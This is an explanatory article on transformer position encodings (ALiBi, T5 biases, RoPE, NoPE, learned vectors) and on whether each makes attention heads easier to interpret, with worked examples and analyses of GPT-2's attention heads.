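# Do relative and rotary position encodings make transformer attention easier to explain?

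## How transformers represent the order of tokens

A transformer is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and today's large language models descend from it. Its central operation, attention, lets each token draw information from other tokens and processes them all in parallel. Older recurrent networks read tokens one at a time, so the order of the text was built into the computation. By itself, attention treats its input as an unordered set, so designers have to supply the order separately, through a position encoding.

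Some position encodings add a vector to each token, and others add a number inside the attention calculation. Most current language models use an encoding that rotates vectors by an angle that grows with position. The choice of encoding affects a model's accuracy and the length of text it can handle. It also determines where position can appear inside the model, and therefore where to look when explaining why one token attended to another.

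### What an attention head computes

For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's learned embedding. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back. An attention layer has several parallel heads (eight per layer in the original transformer), and each head multiplies the residual vector by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, the query, key and value. The head compares a token's query with other tokens' keys to determine how much the token attends to each of them. The value is the information a token passes on to tokens that attend to it.

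For a token at position $i$ and a token at position $j$, the head takes the dot product of query and key and divides by the square root of their length $d$. The result is the attention score, which many papers call a logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l\le i}e^{s_{il}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j$$

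A final learned matrix maps $o_i$ back into the residual stream. The sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Language models need this mask because they are trained to predict the next token and must not see it in advance. The table of weights $a_{ij}$ is called the head's attention pattern, and the offset $i-j$ is how many tokens back token $j$ is from token $i$.

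This example computes attention without using the order of the tokens. The three tokens are "only Ann left", the head has two coordinates, and we ignore the constant $\sqrt d$. The query at "left" is (1, 1), and the keys are (0, 1) for "only", (2, 0) for "Ann" and (1, −1) for "left". The scores are then 1, 2 and 0, and softmax gives weights of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the head's output is (0.24, 0.67).

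Swapping the first two words of "Only Ann left" gives "Ann only left", which means that Ann did nothing more than leave, rather than that nobody else left. Yet the same three embeddings enter the first layer, so "left" has the same query, attends to the same keys with the same scores, and gets the same output vector. Li (2026) states the general result in the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers*. If $X$ is the list of input vectors and $P$ is any reordering of it, attention without a mask satisfies $\mathrm{Attn}(PX)=P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X)$, so reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. The causal mask weakens this slightly, because "Ann" can attend to "only" in one order but not the other, which gives later layers indirect information about the order.

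### The main schemes

The original transformer used added position vectors. Before the first layer, the model adds to each token embedding $e_i$ a vector $p_i$ that depends on the position:

$$h_i=e_i+p_i$$

In the learned version, $p_i$ is simply row $i$ of a table that training fills in, as in GPT-2. The table has a last row, so the model has no vector for any position beyond it. Vaswani and colleagues preferred a fixed formula built from sine and cosine waves, in which coordinates $2k$ and $2k+1$ of the vector are

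$$p_{i,2k}=\sin\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2k/D}}\right),\qquad p_{i,2k+1}=\cos\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2k/D}}\right)$$

with $D$ the width of the residual stream. The fastest wave repeats about every six tokens and the slowest takes close to 63,000. The reason for the choice was a guess about learning: for any fixed offset, the vector at the later position is a linear function of the vector at the earlier one, which might make it easy for a head to attend a set distance back. When Vaswani and colleagues tried learned vectors instead, they got nearly identical results.

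Score biases leave the embeddings alone. They add to the attention score a number that depends only on the offset:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}+b(i-j)$$

The T5 model learns these numbers. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes 32 of them per head, one for each range of offsets, with all layers sharing the same set. The ranges widen with distance, and a single number covers all offsets beyond 128 tokens. A single layer therefore cannot distinguish an offset of 200 from one of 2,000, although later layers can become somewhat sensitive to long distances by combining local information from earlier layers.

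ALiBi (attention with linear biases), introduced in *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021), sets $b(i-j)=-m(i-j)$, so the penalty grows linearly with distance. Each head has its own slope $m$, which is fixed before training rather than learned. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. A head with a steep slope attends to little beyond nearby tokens, while one with a shallow slope can still attend to distant ones. The paper also tested learned slopes, but models that used them did not extrapolate well to inputs longer than the training texts.

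Rotary encoding, or RoPE, comes from Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*. It splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the plane numbered $k$ the angle at position $i$ is $i\theta_k$, where $\theta_k=10000^{-2k/d}$ is the plane's frequency. The first plane turns by one radian per token, the last by roughly a ten-thousandth of that. Writing $R_i$ for the matrix that performs all these turns at position $i$, the score becomes

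$$s_{ij}=\frac{(R_iq_i)\cdot(R_jk_j)}{\sqrt d}=\frac{q_i^{\top}R_{j-i}\,k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

The scheme is designed to make the second equality hold. Turning both arrows by the same amount doesn't change the angle between them, so the two rotations partly cancel and only their difference, which the offset determines, remains in the score. The score is also a sum with one term per plane, so each frequency's contribution can be examined separately.

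EleutherAI's 2021 explainer *Rotary Embeddings* derives the use of rotation from a requirement on the function $f$ that encodes position into a vector: the dot product of $f(q,i)$ and $f(k,j)$ may depend on position only through $i-j$. The explainer treats each pair of coordinates as a complex number, with a length and an angle. Setting $i=j$ shows that $f$ cannot change the lengths, and comparing neighbouring positions shows that the angle has to grow by the same amount at every step. Rotating each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position meets both conditions.

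NoPE means no position encoding. The attention score is just $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$, as in the worked example, so the model can get information about token order only from the causal mask.

The following scores are for the token "left" attending to earlier tokens, with the same three words, queries and keys. The ALiBi row uses a slope of 1/2, and the RoPE row uses a single plane with a frequency of one radian per token. The score of "left" with itself is 0 in every row.

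| Scheme | "only", two back | "Ann", one back | "only", one back | "Ann", two back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ALiBi | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| RoPE | 0.49 | −0.60 | 1.38 | −2.65 |

The first two columns of numbers belong to "only Ann left" and the last two to "Ann only left". Both encodings distinguish the two sentences. Under ALiBi, moving a word from one token back to two lowers its score by 0.5, whichever word it is. Under RoPE, the same move lowers the score of "only" by 0.89 and that of "Ann" by 2.05, because the effect of a rotation depends on where the arrows initially pointed. Distance doesn't always lower a rotary score. "Only" scores higher at one token back than it would with no rotation, and Li warns against assuming a steady decline for any particular query and key, since the underlying terms oscillate.

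### Relative and rotary are different claims

The schemes in this list differ in two ways that discussions of position encoding often merge. First, the position signal in an absolute scheme depends on where each token stands in the text, while in a relative scheme it depends only on the offset between two tokens. Second, the signal can enter the calculation by addition or by rotation. Sinusoidal and learned vectors are absolute and added. T5's bias and ALiBi are relative and added. RoPE uses rotation and is relative as far as the attention score is concerned.

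*Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also classifies position vectors, T5 and ALiBi as additive encodings and RoPE as multiplicative, because RoPE's rotation acts on the match between query and key, while the others add a separate term. Evidence that T5's biases are easy to read therefore supports relative encodings, or additive ones, but not rotation. GPT-2 differs from a rotary model such as Llama both in using absolute positions and in adding them, so comparing the two cannot show which property made a difference. Comparing ALiBi with RoPE better isolates the effect of adding versus rotating, because both depend on the offset between tokens.

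A position encoding can have both absolute and relative properties. Su and colleagues describe RoPE as encoding absolute position with a rotation matrix while building relative position into attention. A rotated key depends on its token's absolute position, but its dot product with a rotated query depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens. The dot product of two sinusoidal position vectors also depends only on the distance between their positions. But no attention head computes that dot product directly, because the model first adds the vectors to the token embeddings and then applies the learned query and key matrices. The model therefore has to learn to use this regularity.

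*The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models with learned position vectors become relative in practice. The models received ordinary sentences with the tokens numbered from, say, 101 instead of 1, so the offsets between tokens stayed the same. This should hardly affect a model that had learned to rely on offsets alone. But GPT-2 gave more than 70% of the test sentences their highest probability at a shift of zero. On a benchmark that measures whether models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, shifts lowered the accuracy of every model family in the study except RoBERTa, which learns by filling in blanks and has no causal mask. Among the OPT models tested, which ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the larger ones were more affected. T5, ALiBi and RoPE have translation invariance by construction,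 meaning that the scores stay the same when every token shifts by the same amount.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding sinusoidal vectors only shifts the input to attention and leaves the attention mechanism unchanged. RoPE inserts a matrix between the query weights and the key weights. In ordinary attention, one can apply any invertible transformation to all the queries and undo it on the keys without changing the function the model computes, so the individual coordinates of a query have no fixed meaning. With RoPE, most such transformations change that function. Apart from reordering whole heads, the ones that don't are those that rotate and rescale each plane separately. The planes of a rotary head are therefore real features of the model that an investigator can identify.

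An added positional term can still depend on content, though. Li describes an older relative scheme, by Peter Shaw and colleagues, that adds a learned vector for each offset to the key. Its positional term is the dot product of that vector with the query, so the preference for a given distance varies with the attending token. Among the relative schemes above, only T5 and ALiBi have a positional term that does not depend on the tokens.

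An added position vector becomes part of the residual stream, so it flows into values as well as queries and keys, and from there into everything later layers read. T5, ALiBi and RoPE change only the attention scores. Press and colleagues note that a layer's output then contains no explicit position information, and they suspected that keeping position separate helps models handle longer texts.

### What current models use

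GPT-2 and GPT-3 used learned vectors and BLOOM used ALiBi, but from 2022 most open language models settled on RoPE, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Their versions of RoPE differed mainly in the base, a constant in the frequency formula. Llama 3 raised it from 10,000 to 500,000, which slows the rotations and helps with long inputs.

The models of 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. Li, who wrote the survey with the help of the AI tool Codex, collected the position schemes from technical reports and published configuration files up to August 2026:

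| Model | Year | Position scheme |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | RoPE on a separate part of each query and key, none on the rest |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | RoPE with a base of 1,000,000 |
| LongCat-Flash | 2025 | 64 rotated coordinates per head, 128 unrotated |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 64 rotated coordinates per head, 192 unrotated |
| Qwen3.6 | 2026 | Partial rotation in full-attention layers, linear attention in the others |
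| Kimi K3 | 2026 | NoPE in full-attention layers, linear attention in the others |

DeepSeek, LongCat and GLM-5 use attention heads that are split into a rotary part and a NoPE part, and a head's score is the sum of the two. These models save memory by storing keys and values in compressed form. Rotation does not fit well with this compression, so their designers keep the rotated coordinates separate.

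Linear attention, which Qwen3.6 and Kimi K3 use in many of their layers, replaces the table of weights with a fixed-size memory that the model updates token by token. In Kimi K3, older content in this memory fades, so recent tokens count for more, and the linear-attention layers provide the information about token order that the full-attention layers lack. According to Li, Kimi's developers value this design because they can train the model on texts of up to a million tokens without rescaling any rotations.

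Other designs use ordinary attention throughout but mix position schemes across layers. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) lists three: iRoPE, RNoPE and SWAN-GPT. All three apply RoPE in only some layers. For inputs longer than those seen in training, they restrict those layers to a window of nearby tokens, while NoPE layers attend to the whole text. Liu and colleagues also trained models of this general type, with 376 million to about a billion parameters. Models that mixed RoPE and NoPE reached a lower training loss than models with RoPE alone, and three parts RoPE to one part NoPE worked best in most of their comparisons. These models are small next to commercial ones, but the results give a reason for mixing the two schemes beyond saving memory.

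In *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) describe a shift in models that alternate local layers with layers that see the whole text. The whole-text layers have moved from RoPE, through a variant called p-RoPE, to NoPE. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) introduced p-RoPE in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, removing the slowest rotations and keeping the fast ones.

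Saying that a model uses RoPE therefore no longer fully describes its position scheme. To explain a head in a recent open model, a researcher needs to know which kind of layer the head is in and, for GLM-5 or LongCat, which of its coordinates RoPE rotates. The position scheme is unknown for models whose developers publish no architecture, such as Qwen3.8-Max, and Li advises against inferring it from earlier models in the same series.

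## What "easier to explain" means and how to test it

The claim that rotary encoding (RoPE) is easier to interpret goes back to the paper that introduced it, where Su and colleagues call it "more interpretable" than earlier relative schemes. They cite a later section as support. In that section they extend the rotation from one plane to many and note that RoPE is multiplicative while other schemes are additive, but they do not analyse any trained attention heads. The claim was already in their first draft of April 2021, which cited the placeholder "Section xxx".

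Su and colleagues describe RoPE as having "a clear theoretical interpretation", and their complaint about older relative schemes explains what they probably meant. Those schemes started from added position vectors. If two tokens each carry a word part and a position part, the dot product of their query and key expands into four terms: word with word, word with position, position with word, and position with position. Designers then replaced or dropped individual terms. Su and colleagues instead derived the rotation from the requirement that position enter the dot product only through the offset between the tokens. RoPE is interpretable in the sense that its designers can say why the formula has its form. Their experiments measure translation quality, training speed and accuracy on language tasks, and don't test whether anyone can say why a trained head attended to a particular word.

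EleutherAI's explainer, which brought RoPE to a wider audience, bases its case for the method on principle and performance and doesn't mention interpretability. It does suggest discarding absolute position, because developers often pack short texts together and cut long ones to fill a training example, so a token's place in the sequence may mean very little.

### The choice in Anthropic's circuit studies

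Researchers at the AI company Anthropic chose a position scheme with interpretability in mind, and it was not RoPE. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, reverse-engineered small transformers with at most two layers, made only of attention heads. They added sinusoidal position vectors $p_i$ to the residual vectors $x_i$ when computing queries and keys, and at no other point:

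$$q_i=W_Q(x_i+p_i),\qquad k_j=W_K(x_j+p_j),\qquad v_j=W_Vx_j$$

This resembles a scheme that Press and colleagues proposed before ALiBi. That scheme is absolute and additive, but it keeps the position vectors out of the values and the residual stream.

Their reason is that the scheme rules out "pointer arithmetic", in which heads copy position vectors around and use them as addresses. Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, show the difference. If "Aunt" appears again after "Aunt Sally", an induction head attends to "Sally" and makes it a more likely next word. In Anthropic's models, a previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about "Aunt" into the vector at "Sally". The induction head then searches for a token that follows an "Aunt".

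*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the second "Aunt" to the first and copies the first one's position vector. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to whatever token is there. Anyone explaining an induction head in GPT-2 therefore has to consider both mechanisms. The second requires position vectors in the residual stream, so Anthropic's models could not use it. Elhage and colleagues point out that RoPE also keeps position out of the residual stream.

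Yet the same paper contains the clearest early objection to RoPE, a parenthetical remark in the model details that the paper's own scheme avoids "the distorted QK matrices like rotary". The QK matrix is the product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, which determines how well any query matches any key. Combined with the token embeddings, it gives a table of how strongly each word in the vocabulary attends to every other word, with about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. RoPE inserts a rotation into the product, giving $W_Q^{\top}R_{j-i}W_K$, so there is a different table for every offset. For the 2,048-token texts in this study, there would be 2,048 tables per head.

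However, according to a footnote in the paper, explaining how a head can attend to a fixed relative position is "straightforward" with rotary encoding, whereas a head that receives sinusoids has to learn a suitable rotation in its own weights. Rotary encoding thus makes a head's preference for a particular distance easier to explain, but makes its preference for particular words harder to read directly from the weights.

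### Five tests

"Easier to explain" can refer to several properties, and a position encoding may have some but not others. Five tests make the claim specific enough to check.

The separation test asks whether the score divides into a content part and a positional part, $s_{ij}=c(x_i,x_j)+b(i,j)$. To apply it, move two different words by the same distance and compare how much their scores change. Under T5 and ALiBi the changes are equal. Under RoPE they differ, as they did for "only" and "Ann". *Momentum Attention* (2026) attributes this to multiplicative coupling between content and position. For a single plane with frequency $\theta$ and offset $n$, leaving out the constant $\sqrt d$, the score is

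$$s=\cos(n\theta)\,(q_1k_1+q_2k_2)+\sin(n\theta)\,(q_1k_2-q_2k_1)$$

Both terms contain the offset and the content, so neither is purely positional. A rotary head can still come close to passing the test if its queries and keys are nearly the same for all tokens, because the brackets are then almost constant and only the offset changes the score. Added position vectors split the score exactly into four terms, but two of these depend on both words and positions.

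The shift test is whether an explanation holds at every absolute position. It requires translation invariance, $s_{i+t,\,j+t}=s_{ij}$ for given queries and keys and any shift $t$, so RoPE, T5 and ALiBi pass by construction. *Group Representational Position Encoding* (2025) derives ALiBi from a general family of matrix transformations that preserves this invariance, so the invariance does not require rotation. Su and colleagues started from a requirement that guarantees invariance but allows words and offset to mix in any way, so RoPE can pass this test and fail the separation test. GPT-2 has no such guarantee, and its predictions changed under shifts in experiments by Sinha and colleagues.

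The concentration test is whether a few heads or coordinates account for most of the effect of position on attention. If they do, a researcher can study those and largely ignore position elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues found a small number of mainly positional heads in their one-layer models, including one that attended to the current or the previous token. These models used added sinusoids to encode position, so this kind of concentration doesn't require relative or rotary encoding.

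RoPE also lets researchers look for concentration inside a head. Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of the query and key arrows in every plane of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google with 128 planes per head. In the first layer, two of the sixteen heads stood out for their use of the fast planes, and both were positional heads. However, arrow length only sets an upper limit on a plane's contribution to the score, because two long arrows at right angles add nothing.

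The intervention test replaces part of the model with what the explanation describes and measures what happens. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported such a test in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. In two-layer models, Redwood's researchers replaced a previous-token head's scores with exact attention to the previous token. They compared the resulting loss, a measure of prediction error, with the loss after ablating the head:

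$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

The replacement recovered 99% of the difference, so "it attends to the previous token" almost completely describes where that head attends. A simple rule for the induction head recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of that head's effect unexplained.

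The result also depends on what the researcher removes. Olsson and colleagues distinguish a full ablation from one that deletes a head's output but leaves later heads' attention patterns unchanged. A previous-token head that only directs an induction head would seem useless under the second method, although the model relies on it.

An explanation passes the length test if it predicts what a head will do in texts longer than those in training. A formula that gives a score at any distance is not enough, because softmax divides attention among all the tokens. Suppose a head scores the previous token 5 points above every other token. That token gets a weight of 0.60 in a text of 100 tokens, but only 0.015 in a text of 10,000. The scores follow the same rule in both texts, but in the longer one the head barely attends to the previous token. Under ALiBi with a slope of 1/2 and equal content scores,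 a token's attention weight on itself is 0.39 at either length, because the penalty makes the weights of distant tokens negligible.

Su and colleagues list flexibility in sequence length among RoPE's benefits. They cite a Chinese-language model whose accuracy rose from 65.0% to 66.8% when the maximum text length increased from 512 to 1,536 tokens. But the model had trained at both lengths, and longer texts provide more context for each prediction, so this is little evidence of how it would handle lengths not seen in training. Barbero and colleagues prove that content matching in the slowly rotating planes cannot stay robust as texts grow longer, because even a slow rotation eventually adds up to a large angle.

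### Guaranteed, found, or relative to a method

Answers to these tests also differ in how far they generalise. The strongest follow from the formula and hold for every head in every model that uses the scheme. Separation and the shift property are of this kind, as is keeping position vectors out of the residual stream:

| Scheme | Score separates into content and position | Score unchanged by a shift | Position vectors stay out of the residual stream |
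|---|---|---|---|
| Added vectors, as in GPT-2 | Partly: two of four terms are mixed | No | No |
| Sinusoids in queries and keys only, as in Elhage and colleagues | Partly: two of four terms are mixed | No | Yes |
| T5 and ALiBi | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RoPE | No | Yes | Yes |

The shift column assumes that the queries and keys stay the same, which may not hold in later layers. RoPE has no advantage over T5 or ALiBi on these three properties, and it lacks one that they have. Its formula does contain the identifiable planes that Tran and colleagues describe, but these help explain attention only if trained models use different planes for different purposes.

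Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any distance, there is a key that makes the attention weight largest at that distance. This counts against the common argument that RoPE is useful because attention decays with distance. The proof shows that positional heads are possible under RoPE, but finding out whether training produces them requires examining trained models. Barbero and colleagues found such heads in Gemma 7B and reported consistent results for Llama 3.1 8B. These findings may not carry over to models with a different design or training, and attributing them to RoPE also requires a controlled comparison with other schemes.

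Some claims that an encoding makes attention easier to explain hold only for a particular method of explanation. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) break the residual stream into features, which are directions that researchers can label with a meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". They write an attention score as a sum over pairs of features, one from the query's token and one from the key's. With RoPE, the score also depends on positional information that is absent from the residual stream, so the features alone don't determine it. Kamath and colleagues expect the approach to extend to all common kinds of attention, but leave the effect of position in their induction example to future work. RoPE complicates this method, but it provides the planes needed by a method that examines scores plane by plane.

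### Why an attention pattern is not an output

All five tests can be applied to attention scores or patterns, but explaining those is only part of explaining what a model writes. A token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores, because softmax makes the weights sum to 1. In the first "only Ann left" example, if the score of "Ann" rises from 2 to 3, the weight of "only" falls from 0.24 to 0.11 although its own score has not changed. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method, since explaining why a head attended to one token may require explaining why it did not attend to the others.

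The attention pattern does not show what information a head moves. Elhage and colleagues observed that when no token matches, heads sometimes attend to a default token with a small value vector, so a large weight transfers very little information. They therefore also plot patterns with each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector.

Finally, a head's role can depend on how later heads use its output. A previous-token head's pattern looks the same whether or not a later induction head uses what it copies, so the pattern alone does not reveal its role. Knowing where the later head attends is not enough either. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, a text that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and ended with a second "Aunt". Their earlier method had traced the answer "Sally" to attention to the first "Sally", but they did not consider this a useful explanation because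 it did not show why the model attended there. The feature pairs helped explain why by showing that the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features in those heads' attention calculation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt.

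## Reading the positional part of a score when position is added

Because GPT-2 adds its position vectors to the token embeddings, later calculations receive words and positions as a single sum. In the first layer, algebra can separate the two, because queries and keys are linear functions of their input, apart from a normalisation step. Separating them in later layers requires statistical estimates. Schemes that add a number to the score, such as T5's and ALiBi, need neither method, because their positional term is already separate.

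### The four terms of a first-layer score

With $e_i+p_i$ as the input at position $i$ and $M=W_Q^{\top}W_K$ as the QK matrix, and leaving out the constant $\sqrt d$ and normalisation, the score expands into four terms:

$$s_{ij}=\underbrace{e_i^{\top}Me_j}_{\text{content–content}}+\underbrace{e_i^{\top}Mp_j}_{\text{content–position}}+\underbrace{p_i^{\top}Me_j}_{\text{position–content}}+\underbrace{p_i^{\top}Mp_j}_{\text{position–position}}$$

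The names follow *DeBERTa* (2020), whose model stores content and position in separate vectors. The attending token comes first in each name. The content–position term measures how strongly the attending word directs attention to a particular place in the text, and the position–content term measures how strongly a place directs attention to a particular word.

Suppose "left" attends to the two words before it, with the same content vectors as in the earlier example: (1, 1) for the query, (0, 1) for the key of "only" and (2, 0) for the key of "Ann". Position 3 adds (1, 0) to the query, position 1 adds (−1, 0) to a key, and position 2 adds (1, 0) to a key.

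| Attended word | Content–content | Content–position | Position–content | Position–position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "only" at position 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "Ann" at position 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| "Ann" at position 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| "only" at position 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Moving either word from position 1 to position 2 raises its score by 4. The two increases must be equal because the query stays the same and the move adds the same vector to either word's key. Under RoPE, the same kind of move changed the two scores by different amounts.

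When position vectors are added, the effect of position on a score doesn't depend on the attended word, but it still depends on the attending word. If the last word were "stayed", with a content query of (−1, 1), the full query would be (0, 1) and the move would change neither score.

### What layer normalisation does to the split

GPT-2 normalises each vector before attention reads it. It subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale and shift. Everything except the division is linear up to a constant, so an analyst can fold it into the weight matrices. The division turns the position–position term into

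$$\frac{p_i^{\top}Mp_j}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}$$

and does the same to the other three. Since $\sigma_j$ depends on both the word and the position at $j$, even the position–position term now varies with the words. In the example, if the division halves the key of "Ann" and leaves that of "only" alone, the move adds 2 to the score of "Ann" and 4 to that of "only".

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) keeps the divisors, which makes its expansion of GPT-2's first-layer scores exact. The expansion has six terms rather than four because GPT-2 also adds a constant bias vector to every query. The two extra terms raise or lower the score of a word or a position, regardless of which token is attending.

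*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) approximates the divisors so that the positional part doesn't depend on the attended word. The approximation is not exact, because the length of the combined vector at a given position varies by about 20% either way depending on the word. In the six first-layer heads Gibson analysed, the approximation typically moved about 5% of the attention to different tokens.

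Kamoda and colleagues removed each of the six terms in turn and measured how much the attention pattern changed. In the two heads they plot, the mixed terms contributed less than the others. The positional bias term rises almost linearly through the text. Because the causal mask hides later tokens, this favours recent ones, much as ALiBi does. The position–position term has a wavy shape, but it also favours nearby tokens. After softmax, the sum of these two terms puts most of the weight close to the attending token.

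Of the two heads, head 7 behaved in real text much as these positional terms predicted, but head 1 did not. Kamoda and colleagues attribute the difference to head 1's strong preference for tokens identical to the attending one. Head 1's content–content scores range from about −50 to over 100, while its position–position scores mostly lie between −40 and 0. An analyst can therefore read the positional part correctly and still mispredict where the head attends.

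### The shape of GPT-2's position vectors

The smallest GPT-2 has 1,024 learned position vectors of 768 numbers each, but three directions account for about 90% of their variation. Along those directions, the vectors form a helix, with the first and last positions as outliers. Of nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five retrained at Stanford, only the largest OpenAI model lacks a clear helix. Kamoda and colleagues suspect that the last vector is undertrained, because GPT-2 never has to predict a token after position 1,024.

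A helix is convenient for relative position because the same rotation and shift along its axis move every point to the next one. A head could therefore use one transformation to look a fixed distance back from anywhere in the text. Vaswani and colleagues chose sinusoids for a similar reason, but GPT-2 learned its helix during training. Wennberg and Henter (2021) found in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models* that the learned position vectors of existing models, and their effects on attention, are close to translation-invariant. The invariance increased during training and was stronger in models that performed better.

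The position vectors are also nearly orthogonal to the token embeddings. Gibson measured a cosine similarity below 0.15 at every position. The main directions of the position vectors use only about 40 of the 768 coordinates. Adding the two vectors is therefore almost like storing them side by side, and a later component can recover either one with little interference.

Mixed terms can remain even when the word and position directions are orthogonal, because the learned matrix $M$ can connect one to the other. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2024) therefore examined $M$ and found three components in most heads: a part that acts on the main positional directions, a diagonal part that strengthens or weakens matches between similar vectors, and noise. If the noise were absent and the diagonal entries were all equal, the mixed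 terms would vanish. Real heads only approximate this, which fits the small but non-zero mixed terms in GPT-2's first layer.

### How previous-token heads find the previous token

A previous-token head might work by lookup, with the query at position 50 matching the vector that marks position 49. Averaging GPT-2's position vectors in groups tests this explanation. With groups of ten, ten neighbouring tokens share the same position vector, so a lookup could not distinguish between them.

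GPT-2's output barely changes when its position embeddings are averaged in groups of 5, 10 or 20, and performance only starts to break down at group sizes of around 50 or 100. When the model copies an earlier phrase containing "apple" or "orange", it still gives the correct word a probability above 99%. The main previous-token heads, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11 (layer and head, both counted from zero), also keep their attention patterns, so they cannot be finding the previous token by an exact lookup in the position table.

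The causal mask provides the missing precision. Early heads that attend broadly to all earlier tokens leave a signal in the residual stream that changes with position. Head 2.2 uses this signal to score later tokens higher, without singling out any one position. The mask removes all tokens after the attending one, and the head gives a low score to tokens that match the attending token, including the token itself. The highest remaining score therefore usually belongs to the token just before the attending one.

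Head 4.11 works differently. It puts about a hundred times as much attention on the previous token as on all others combined, and its raw scores peak exactly one token back. It appears to combine the rougher signals of six earlier heads. Averaging the positional signal just before layer 2 badly damages head 2.2, while averaging it just before layer 4 hardly affects head 4.11. But preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupts head 4.11. It also works less well when two consecutive tokens are identical, as one would expect if the earlier heads avoid attending to tokens identical to the current one.

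GPT-2 still needs position vectors. The early heads need approximate positions, and a quick inspection of the first layer suggested that heads 0.4 and 0.7 depend on the fine differences that averaging removes. But an explanation of head 4.11 based only on the position table and that head's weights would miss most of how it works.

### Extending the split to later layers

After the first layer, the residual stream no longer contains the original position vectors in a simple form. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) tested how position affects the model's tendency to attend heavily to the first token. In 40-token texts, tokens in the second half gave the first token an average attention weight of 0.56. Replacing the first token's position vector with the second position's reduced this weight to 3% of its original value, so the tendency depends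 on position.

They then intervened after the first layer's MLP, the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately. Swapping the first two tokens' original position vectors at this point preserved 99% of the attention to the first token, while swapping the MLP-transformed versions preserved only 6%. Later heads therefore use the transformed signal, and multiplying their QK matrices by the original position table would give the wrong positional term.

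Averaging over many texts offers a way to estimate what the later heads do receive. Song and Zhong ran thousands of texts through a model and split each residual vector into four parts. For text $c$, position $t$ and a given layer,

$$h_{c,t}=\mu+\mathrm{pos}_t+\mathrm{ctx}_c+\mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors. The positional part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ across texts, minus $\mu$, and the context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average within text $c$, minus $\mu$. The residual is what remains. Treating the context part and the residual together as content gives a four-term score of the same form as in the first layer.

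In GPT-2, the positional parts form smooth curves, often spirals, in most layers and are nearly orthogonal to the context parts. Song and Zhong prove that if the similarity between positions changes smoothly, a few low-frequency waves can describe nearly all of it, which explains the curves' simple shape. They also show that this smoothness depends on the training data. In a small transformer trained to do addition, the ten lowest frequencies explained only about half of the pattern, compared with more than 99% in GPT-2.

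They used the split to study heads involved in induction. The position–position term was mainly responsible for attention to neighbouring tokens, while the content–content term dominated when a head attended to an identical token or to the token after an earlier copy. They conclude that induction heads match tokens and do not memorise distances. However, "content" here includes anything that earlier heads have copied into the vector, such as the identity of the preceding token, which depends on word order.

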